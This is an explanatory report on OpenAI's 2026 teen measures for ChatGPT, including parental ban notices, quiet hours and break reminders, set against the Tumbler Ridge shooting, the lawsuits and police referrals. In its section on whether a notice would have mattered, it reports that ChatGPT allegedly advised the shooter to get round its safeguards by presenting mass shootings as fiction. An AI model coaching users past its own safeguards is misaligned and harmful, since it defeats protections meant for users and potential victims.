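# OpenAI's July 2026 teen measures for ChatGPT: notices to parents about bans, break reminders, quiet hours and the case for teen access

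## What did OpenAI change in July 2026, and what existed already?

In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans their teenager's ChatGPT account over violence. The notice goes only to a parent who has linked their own account to the teenager's, and it never includes the conversation that led to the ban. OpenAI announced the change on 13 July in a few lines at the top of a September 2025 post. On 16 July it published *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), an essay in which it argues for letting teenagers use AI with safeguards and promises them more frequent break reminders.

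The notice to parents followed public anger over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account without alerting the authorities. Several of the other controls OpenAI described that week had already existed for most of a year, though readers of the press coverage could easily have thought they were new.

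### Who may use ChatGPT, and what a linked parent sees

ChatGPT is open to people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But linking a parent's account to the teen's is optional, so a 15-year-old can use ChatGPT for years without a linked parent account.

Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who wants to invite a teenager opens the settings menu, chooses "Parental controls", and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. ChatGPT then sends a link by text or email, and the parent gains no control until the teenager accepts. One parent can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one parent or guardian at a time, so in a household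 with two parents, OpenAI's alerts go directly to only one of them.

Once the accounts are linked, the parent can change a fixed list of settings, and the teenager can see most of them but cannot change them. The parent also receives safety notifications, OpenAI's term for messages about a serious concern, by email, text message or push notification. These are on by default but may take a few hours to start working after linking.

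The link gives parents no access to their teen's chats, chat history or live activity. A safety notification briefly describes the type of concern and, where relevant, what OpenAI has done to the account. OpenAI's support staff will not provide the transcript if a parent asks for it.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts. So a parent cannot impose these controls or keep them in place without the teenager's consent. The link also ends automatically once ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or over.

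### The controls of September 2025

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. The launch post, OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025) (German for "Introducing parental controls"), set out what a linked parent could do from that day:

- set quiet hours, meaning times when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT;
- turn off voice mode;
- remove the ability to create and edit images;
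- turn off memory, so that ChatGPT neither saves details from past chats nor draws on them;
- keep the teenager's conversations out of the training of OpenAI's models;
- relax a filter on sensitive content, which comes on automatically with the link and reduces graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay.

The launch also introduced the self-harm alert. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI contacts the parent if they see acute distress. OpenAI admitted at the time that a determined user could get round the guardrails and that some alerts would be false alarms. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that had advised on the design, called the controls "a good starting point".

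In December 2025 OpenAI updated its rules for how its models should behave with users under 18, as eWeek reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. It also rolled out age prediction, a system that estimates whether a user is a minor. By late July 2026 the parents' menu had two more switches for ChatGPT Work, a part of the product that can run code and visit websites. One stops that code from connecting to online services, and the other turns off the built-in browser. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the help page, lists both.

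In late July, OpenAI's help page listed training on a teenager's conversations as off by default. By late October the page listed it as on, and it still did at the start of December. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the default or corrected an error on the page, so a parent who cares about this would need to check the setting itself.

### What July added

The update of 13 July made two changes. First, OpenAI would alert a parent when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI said it intended these alerts to be narrow and not to cover fiction, gaming, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. Second, parents could now use their own controls to turn on Study Mode, in which ChatGPT guides a student with questions and hints before giving an answer.

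The essay of 16 July repeated both and added the break reminders. It described the older controls (quiet hours, the switches for voice and images, and the self-harm alert) in the same few paragraphs as the new measures. OpenAI used the past tense for these ("We built"), but that is easy to miss. The table separates the older controls from the new measures.

| Measure | Status in July 2026 | What was different |
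|---|---|---|
| Ban notice | New | OpenAI tells the linked parent when it deactivates the teenager's account over acts of violence |
| Break reminders for teenagers | More frequent | OpenAI gave no interval in July |
| Parent's switch for Study Mode | New | Teenagers could already turn the mode on themselves |
| Quiet hours | Restated | Nothing; available since 29 September 2025 |
| Switches for voice mode and image generation | Restated | Nothing; available since 29 September 2025 |
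| Self-harm alert | Restated | Nothing; available since 29 September 2025 |

The July ban notice covered only permanent account closures, the heaviest penalty OpenAI can apply. OpenAI's help page on account restrictions also lists warnings, which leave the account open, and temporary suspensions. A teenager could receive a warning about violent content without OpenAI notifying the parent.

The Study Mode switch makes new chats start in Study Mode. According to OpenAI, it doesn't affect chats inside projects or GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build. The switch and the ban notice both require a teenager's account to be linked to a parent's. Break reminders don't, so they are the only one of the three July changes that could reach teenagers without linked accounts.

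Press coverage began on the day of the essay. *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* (Priyadarshini, 2026) presented age prediction, break reminders and stronger parental controls as an expansion of ChatGPT's teen safety features, although age prediction was already running. Reports that led with the ban notice followed on 18 July. Engadget correctly described scheduled hours and self-harm alerts as features from the previous year, and the notice about violence as new.

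### The "time limits" are quiet hours

Quiet hours let a parent set a start and end time between which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. A guide from Internet Matters shows parents choosing the days of the week as well. Outside those hours, the teenager can use ChatGPT for as long as they like. Some accounts of the controls give the impression that parents can limit a teenager's total minutes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*, from the launch in September 2025, said the new tools could "set time limits for children", but the feature it was describing is quiet hours.

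In August 2026, ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), a CNN story, listed quiet hours among the options OpenAI was "also adding", although parents had first received them eleven months earlier. The new schedule that month was study hours, during which ChatGPT stays available but new chats open in Study Mode.

Quiet hours have become more flexible since July. In late July, OpenAI allowed one window at a time. By late October, a parent could set several blocks, according to the version of OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* then online, which listed schedules but no daily cap on minutes. The full table of settings on OpenAI's help page on 1 December 2026 included quiet hours and study hours, both off until a parent schedules them, but still nothing that counts time spent. To limit use to an hour a day, a parent therefore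 has to block the other 23 hours.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures into a package called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes protections and learning features that the company applies automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The global rollout began the same day, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Much of the package already existed, including Study Mode, break reminders and stricter handling of self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual material. ABC11 reported that the break reminders now had a published threshold of 90 minutes' activity within three hours. In August OpenAI added study hours, a reminder that steers students towards Study Mode when they seem to be using ChatGPT to shortcut an assignment,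 and a caution before a teenager uploads a private or sensitive image. It also tightened the rules on companionship, so that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The company said it was adding alerts about eating disorders for parents with linked accounts.

OpenAI put all the protections under one name, but some still come with the account while others require a linked parent. A 14-year-old with no linked parent gets the content rules and the break reminders, but no parent receives a notice if OpenAI bans that teen over violence.

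The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, reviewed the package and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which had welcomed the first controls a year earlier.

On 30 October OpenAI announced further changes concerning violence. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even in answer to questions that look harmless. It would also be able to end a chat in which a user of any age appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI might pause an account after several such chats, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle.

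The July notice covered only bans. OpenAI said it was working on a separate alert for parents of teenagers whose accounts it pauses (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). By 1 December, OpenAI's help page listed two such alerts, one for a chat that ChatGPT ends over a serious concern about violence and one for a temporary suspension on the same grounds. Both were still rolling out, and some linked parents did not yet have them.

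## Why did OpenAI begin telling parents about bans for violence?

OpenAI began alerting parents in September 2025, a month after a couple sued it over their son's suicide, but at first only about self-harm. Violence against other people became a pressing concern in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and the public learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. The July 2026 ban notice works like the self-harm alert, by sending a message to a linked parent, but covers violence. OpenAI has not named Tumbler Ridge as its reason, but the timing suggests a connection.

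### The Raine case and the first alerts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him and advised him on how to do it.

A week after the suit, OpenAI previewed its plan to let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. Axios reported that the company was also starting to use its reasoning models, which it considered more consistent in applying safety guidelines, for conversations that showed acute distress. On 16 September Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on the harm chatbots can do to young people. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a minor who was having suicidal thoughts. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent,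 it would contact the authorities.

OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September. Parents could expect an alert some hours after a worrying conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. OpenAI accepted the risk of false alarms because it thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

It applied that reasoning only to self-harm. For another nine months, a teenager who wrote about shooting other people could lose their account without their parents hearing of it.

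More families have since sued, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged a child's suicide. OpenAI has disputed the claims, ABC11 reported in August 2026.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the gap correctly at the time. Some of the July 2026 coverage got the dates wrong, including Engadget's, which placed the shooting in 2025.

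The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 17, who had been describing scenarios that involved gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one family's complaint, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The system passed the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account.

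A group of OpenAI staff debated whether to notify law enforcement, but the company's leaders decided against it, as Mother Jones (2026) reported. OpenAI went to the police only when it saw a "credible and imminent" danger that someone would be hurt, and the leaders judged that this case fell short. In a claim that no court has yet tested, the people now suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

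Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to the Canadian government signed on 26 February 2026. She wrote that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). Both sides agree that OpenAI saw talk of gun violence and took it seriously enough to ban the user, but they disagree about whether those conversations should have led it to expect an attack.

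O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date to ChatGPT. It seems the older criteria gave more weight to those details, and that a user could write at length about shooting people without meeting the threshold.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public following the shooting. OpenAI's letter mentions one further account, while CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, refers to "various accounts".

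### The shooting, the summons and the apology

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Afterwards, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, with information about her and her use of ChatGPT. 1News (2026) reported that the public learned of the ban about ten days after the shooting, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

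Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, then summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain the company's safety protocols and its threshold for reporting threats (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). They met on 24 February, and Solomon was disappointed with the meeting.

In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its rules for referring cases to the police, set up a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement, point distressed users to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return. OpenAI also acknowledged that under its newer rules, it "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it discovered the account today. It did not promise to tell parents anything. The closest it came was an offer to work with the government on best practices for violent cases, including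 "unique considerations for youth".

Besides seeking a rule for future cases, Solomon asked Altman in early March to have OpenAI review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for greater openness from AI companies rather than more reporting to the police, because safety has to be balanced against users' privacy.

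In the second half of April, Altman wrote in a letter to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### What OpenAI promised in April

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, set out OpenAI's approach to violence. Much of the post described what the company already did. It trains ChatGPT to refuse help with planning violence, watches for patterns visible only across a long conversation, and has people review the accounts its systems flag. When it bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has given no target, method or time.

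The post also said, "Most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between OpenAI and the user". The only alerts to parents it described were for signs of acute distress. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would tell parents with linked accounts about bans for violence.

For adults, OpenAI promised and has since introduced a feature called Trusted Contact, which lets a user name someone for OpenAI to notify when the user may need support. OpenAI developed it with clinicians and suicide-prevention organizations. It says trained staff review every notification before it goes out and try to do so within an hour. The user has to choose the contact, so the feature would not help an adult who wanted no one to know.

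### The lawsuits over violence

The first Tumbler Ridge families sued the day after OpenAI's April post. One of the seven suits was on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter had gravely wounded. According to Michigan Public (2026), her complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, played a crucial role in the events, and that OpenAI's leaders chose to deactivate the account although the safety team had urged them to notify the authorities.

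In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's risks to minors, alleging among other things that the chatbot had helped mass shooters. OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading protections," ABC11 reported.

The Canadian litigation grew in September, when another 30 plaintiffs sued, including teachers at the school and people who were students there on the day of the shooting, according to Chiang (2026) in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and called this disgraceful. The province filed its own suit later that month over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler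 Ridge shooting*.

By November there were 41 suits, all before a federal court in California. OpenAI had argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear them. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss them all, on the grounds that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

The dispute over that duty centers on whether ChatGPT is comparable to a therapist. California law requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reported. If Stacey's argument succeeds, the law could require OpenAI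 to warn someone in cases it now handles under its own rules.

On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. Corley allowed only narrow redactions and held back, for now, the parts about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to "an individual who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

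The RCMP is still investigating the shooting, and in October US prosecutors charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with Van Rootselaar. In August a Massachusetts district attorney charged a 17-year-old with murdering his mother and brother. The prosecutor's office said the teenager had talked with ChatGPT beforehand about "theoretical ideas or fantasies regarding killing his family". OpenAI had announced the ban notice a month earlier, but it would only have sent one if it had banned his account, and ABC11 did not report a ban.

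### OpenAI's stated reasons, and Moonshot's part

OpenAI has explained the notice only as a way to help families. In its update of 13 July, it described bans for violence as one of the situations "where a teen may need urgent adult support". Three days later, it added that the notice lets parents know when something serious has happened, respects the teenager's privacy, and encourages conversation and support offline. OpenAI did not mention Tumbler Ridge or the lawsuits in either text.

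Reporters drew the link to Tumbler Ridge. Engadget mentioned the new notice alongside OpenAI's earlier promise to strengthen its safety protocols after the shooting, but quoted no one at the company connecting the two. The timing supports the inference that the shooting led to the notice. Seven families were already suing when OpenAI changed its practice on the same kind of ban that had caused the scandal. The Canadian Press' *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 7 July, six days before the announcement, that the province might sue as well.

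But OpenAI had been expanding its alerts to parents since the Raine case, and might have extended them to violence anyway. Tumbler Ridge probably explains why OpenAI added violence next and did so that summer. Nothing OpenAI has published shows how much Tumbler Ridge influenced the decision.

OpenAI named one outside adviser, Moonshot, an organization that works to prevent online violence and is unrelated to the Chinese AI company of the same name. Engadget wrote that OpenAI worked with Moonshot to develop the notice, but OpenAI said only that it "consulted with several experts, including Moonshot" while developing its features for families. OpenAI has not said what Moonshot recommended or whether anyone tested the notice with parents before launch.

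Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, supported the notices by arguing that parents need the right information to step in early. She has seen in her organization's work how much parents matter in keeping teenagers safe online. She called a notice "with a route to more context" a critical first step, and one of many measures that will be needed. In the example OpenAI published, that route is a "Learn More" button, which opens a longer message saying that OpenAI has deactivated the account under its policy on acts of violence.

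### Would a ban notice have mattered at Tumbler Ridge?

In Van Rootselaar's case, no notice could have reached a parent. She was 17 when OpenAI banned her, young enough for a notice to be sent, but parental controls did not yet exist, so she had no linked parent to tell. She turned 18, and became too old for the controls, on 4 August 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI launched them.

If the July 2026 rules had been in force in June 2025, she and a parent would still have had to link their accounts beforehand, and she could have refused or ended the link at any time. The parent would most likely have been her mother, with whom she lived, since she was estranged from her father.

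It is hard to know what a notice would have added. The police had visited the home several times over her mental health, most recently that spring, so her mother already knew that something was badly wrong. She may not have known that her child was describing gun violence to ChatGPT in terms that led OpenAI's reviewers to debate calling the police. The household also had guns. The RCMP has confirmed that officers seized firearms there at some point in the two years before the shooting and later returned them to their lawful owner. A specific warning about violence might have prompted a parent to remove the guns or ask the police for help. It might equally have made little difference to a family that had already had many warnings.

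The warning would also have come only once, at the time of the ban. US prosecutors allege that from November 2025, five months later, Van Rootselaar discussed preparations for the attack with the man they have charged. By then she was an adult using a second account, which would have had no parent linked to it.

Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised her on getting round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press. OpenAI does not intend the ban notice to cover fiction or abstract questions. OpenAI did catch her first account, but a teenager who disguised a plan well enough might never be banned, in which case OpenAI would not notify the parents.

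In February, O'Leary said OpenAI would now report such an account to the police. Of the changes, this is the most likely to have made a difference in Van Rootselaar's case. It would have applied whether she was 17 or 18, and whether or not a parent's account was linked to hers.

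## How does a ban lead to a notice to a parent?

The process starts when OpenAI's software flags a teenager's conversation. OpenAI then decides whether the conversation broke its rules on violence. If it did, OpenAI closes the account and sends the linked parent a short message. It tells the parent that the account was closed because of violence, but not what the teenager wrote. OpenAI has described these steps in outline, leaving out details that would matter to a family, including whether a person always checks the case before the parent is told.

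### From a flagged conversation to a ban

OpenAI uses automated tools to scan what people write and how they behave on ChatGPT. In its April post on community safety, it listed classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files against digital fingerprints of known harmful material. It did not give a threshold for flagging a conversation or any error rates.

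Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. OpenAI uses people at this stage because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the user meant. The reviewers can dismiss the case, send it on for closer examination, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence. The ban is for breaking the rules, so a user can be banned without having any real intention of hurting anyone.

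Once OpenAI finds an offense that warrants a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It calls its policy on using its tools to assist violence "zero-tolerance", which suggests that a single conversation can be enough for a ban. The April post doesn't explain who makes the final decision or how long a case usually takes.

It is also unclear whether a person reviews every ban. OpenAI wrote in April that trained staff assess flagged accounts, and it mentioned no exceptions. But on its help page for parents, OpenAI promises human review only for alerts about self-harm and disordered eating, which specially trained reviewers evaluate before they go out. For account deactivations, it says only that review processes "may differ". That could mean that a different team reviews them or that software handles some cases alone.

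### What reaches the parent

In the screens OpenAI published in July, the alert a parent first sees mentions only an important update about the child's ChatGPT account. 24matins' *ChatGPT va prévenir les parents si un ado est exclu pour violence* (2026) described it the same way. Only the longer message behind the "Learn More" button mentions the ban. The vague wording protects the teenager if somebody else sees the parent's phone, but a busy parent could mistake the alert for routine account mail.

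OpenAI sends the notice by email, text message or push notification, unless the parent has opted out or the teenager has ended the link. It does not say how soon it sends the notice, and it warns parents that safety notifications are not real-time monitoring.

According to OpenAI's help page, besides the type of concern and the action taken, a notification may include support resources or directions for contacting OpenAI. The listed contents do not include whom the teenager threatened, whether OpenAI thought the threat was real, or whether it also called the police.

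On the same page, OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help the teenager reach someone they trust, a professional or a crisis helpline. If anyone may be in immediate danger, it advises parents to call the emergency services. This advice is sensible, but OpenAI wrote it for every kind of safety notification, and most of it fits self-harm better than violence. In late October the page had no advice on, for example, locking away weapons or warning a person the teenager might hurt.

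### Questions and appeals

A teenager who thinks the ban was a mistake can appeal through a link in OpenAI's deactivation email. People who can't get to that email can use an online form, and OpenAI directs anyone who lost access without receiving the email to its support chat. OpenAI asks for the account's ID numbers and relevant context about how the person used ChatGPT. It says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome.

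Parents can ask OpenAI's support staff questions but can't see the conversation, so they have to rely on what the teenager tells them to judge whether the ban was fair. The help page for parents doesn't mention appealing on a teenager's behalf, so the practical course is probably for parent and teenager to file the appeal together.

The page also does not list a follow-up message for a successful appeal. If OpenAI restores an account after a mistaken ban, the parent may find out only from the teenager.

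### What counts as violence

OpenAI has described which bans lead to a notice in three slightly different ways. On 13 July it referred to bans for "violent activity". Three days later it referred to accounts closed over "violent threats or acts of violence online". Its help page refers to conversations "relating to acts of violence". The second is the most exact because it makes clear that a threat is enough.

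OpenAI introduced its exclusions (fiction, gaming, news and politics, general anger and abstract questions) with the words "such as", so these are only examples. A history essay about a war would presumably be excluded too.

OpenAI presents the exclusions as limits on the notice, but it sends a notice after banning someone. The exclusions would protect a teenager who writes horror stories from a ban only if reviewers applied them when deciding whether to ban. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to ban the teenager and then withhold the notice. It hasn't said which it does. If a reviewer mistakes a story for a plan, the teenager could lose the account and the parent could get a notice saying the ban was for violence.

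One can only infer from these general rules how OpenAI would treat a borderline conversation. Suppose a student asks for help with a short story about a shooting and names the fictional school after her own. The story shouldn't lead to a notice on its own, because it is fiction. The real name might well make the software more likely to flag it, and a reviewer would then look at the rest of the conversation. If she had also asked which doors at the school are unlocked at lunchtime, or written outside the story about wanting particular classmates dead, the reviewer would have reason to think the story was a cover. The reporting on Tumbler Ridge suggests that people do use fiction this way to get round ChatGPT's safeguards.

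Anger is harder to judge because the same sentence can be harmless or serious. A boy who types that he is going to kill his brother for breaking his games console is probably just angry. If he comes back to the idea over several days and starts to mention a method and a time, it looks more like a threat. The exclusions include no test for when anger becomes a threat, so the result depends on the reviewer's judgment.

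A ban notice depends on the teenager breaking a rule, so it misses threats that come from other people. For example, a girl might paste in a classmate's threat to bring a knife to school and ask ChatGPT what she should do. A reviewer who reads the conversation in context should leave her account alone, because she didn't make the threat. Her parents would then get no ban notice, although she may be in danger.

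Finally, a teenager might ask how to build a pipe bomb without mentioning anyone he wants to hurt. OpenAI's April summary of its usage policies listed weapons development separately from threats and from violence, so OpenAI could ban him under the rule on weapons. It is unclear whether his parents would then get a notice, though most parents would want one.

### How the notice compares with other responses

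OpenAI can also respond to a worrying conversation with the older self-harm alert or a referral to the police. Each response has its own trigger, and the table compares them with the ban notice.

| | Self-harm alert | Ban notice | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern | OpenAI closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
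| Reviewer | Specially trained people, before OpenAI sends the alert | Unclear; OpenAI says the process "may differ" | Staff who investigate in depth, with outside experts on difficult cases |
| Recipient | Linked parent | Linked parent | Police or other authorities |
| Content | Type of concern and sources of support; no conversation | Closure of the account, the policy behind it and how to get help; no conversation | No published list; in one case, the user's own messages, according to his lawyer |

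OpenAI designed the self-harm alert to go out when reviewers are worried enough, even if the teenager has broken no rule. However, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts when they discussed self-harm on newly linked accounts. The disordered eating alert works the same way but covers only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI has no matching alert for a teenager whose talk of violence worries reviewers but doesn't break the rules. Until the changes of late October, OpenAI would tell a parent about violence only if it had decided to close the teenager's account.

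OpenAI can refer a user of any age to the police, with or without a linked account. One conversation could lead to both a referral and a ban notice. OpenAI hasn't explained how it coordinates the two, such as whether it would delay the notice to a parent to avoid disturbing an investigation.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

In 2025 OpenAI summarized its referral rule. If ChatGPT detected that someone was planning to harm others, human reviewers examined the conversation and could report the user if they saw an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

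By April 2026 OpenAI had published more detail. Staff now pass cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a more in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI says only a limited subset of cases reach this stage. It notifies the police if the risk to others is both imminent and credible, even if the user hasn't spelled out a plan. The post doesn't include the criteria, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI would assess a particular conversation.

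OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave almost no detail. It did not break the total down by country or result, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. The total doesn't show how many of the users were teenagers, or whether OpenAI is referring more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge.

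OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man, who denies guilt, was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

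These dates mean he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter its count covers. The case still illustrates what the police may receive. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's queries without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police got the user's own words, which OpenAI never gives to a parent.

### An invented example

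This invented example shows how the steps fit together. Tom is 15, and his account is linked to his mother's. One Tuesday evening he tells ChatGPT that he is going to stab a boy in his year on Friday, and asks how to get a knife past the bag check at school. ChatGPT refuses to help.

OpenAI's software flags the conversation. A reviewer reads it and several earlier chats in which Tom complained about the same boy, and concludes that this is a threat, not just general anger. OpenAI closes the account and emails Tom a link to appeal.

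Tom's mother gets a text about an important update to her child's account. She taps "Learn More" and reads that OpenAI has deactivated the account under its policy on acts of violence. She doesn't know about the other boy, the knife or Friday. When she contacts OpenAI, support staff say they can't share the conversation, so she has to ask Tom, who says it was a joke.

Because Tom named a person and a day, the reviewer would probably have referred the case for deeper investigation. If the investigators found the risk imminent and credible, OpenAI would also notify the police, and the officers who came to the house could know more about what Tom wrote than his mother does.

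If Tom had unlinked his account from his mother's on Monday, OpenAI would have told her about that, but not about the ban. OpenAI could still have referred the case to the police.

### The changes of late October

The measures OpenAI announced on 30 October apply before a conversation leads to a ban. OpenAI said it would start rolling them out within weeks.

The first is the limit on what teenagers can learn about weapons and security systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI already barred help with planning violence and limited help that could lead a teenager to a weapon. The new rule therefore mainly affects questions that look innocent. A 16-year-old who asks how a school's alarm system works may now get a less useful answer, whatever their reason. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm a violent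 situation and how to approach a trusted adult.

Users of every age will get less detail about past mass attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask how an attack affected the victims and their communities, and what the warning signs were.

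ChatGPT will also become more cautious with anyone whose recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same stricter limits to everyone it predicts is under 18, even without those signs. OpenAI didn't define these warning signs and said it was still working on how to recognize them reliably, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

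The largest change for families is that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. This pause, which OpenAI calls a temporary safety suspension, is a lighter penalty than a ban. It limits access for a period but does not by itself close the account permanently. The user waits and follows the instructions in the suspension message. After a ban, the account stays closed unless an appeal succeeds.

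The reasons for the two penalties also differ. OpenAI bans people for breaking its policy on violence. It may pause an account because the user keeps bringing up violence, which someone could do without making a threat or a plan.

On 1 December OpenAI was still rolling out its alerts for pauses and for single chats that ChatGPT ends, so not every linked parent would hear of a pause. These newer alerts could reach parents in cases that wouldn't lead to a ban notice. For example, a student might spend a week on a school project about a past shooting. OpenAI's exclusions cover discussing the news and asking abstract questions, so the project shouldn't lead to a ban. But if ChatGPT wrongly treated the research as a fixation and ended several chats, OpenAI might pause the account and alert the parents, even though the student had broken no rule. OpenAI wrote these exclusions in July, when it had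 a narrower set of alerts.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. It says the reports will explain how it detects and responds to violence, and include anonymized examples and relevant data. The first will cover July to December 2026, including the first five and a half months of ban notices. But Rijo noted that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends, and OpenAI itself will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

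## Do the alerts to parents work?

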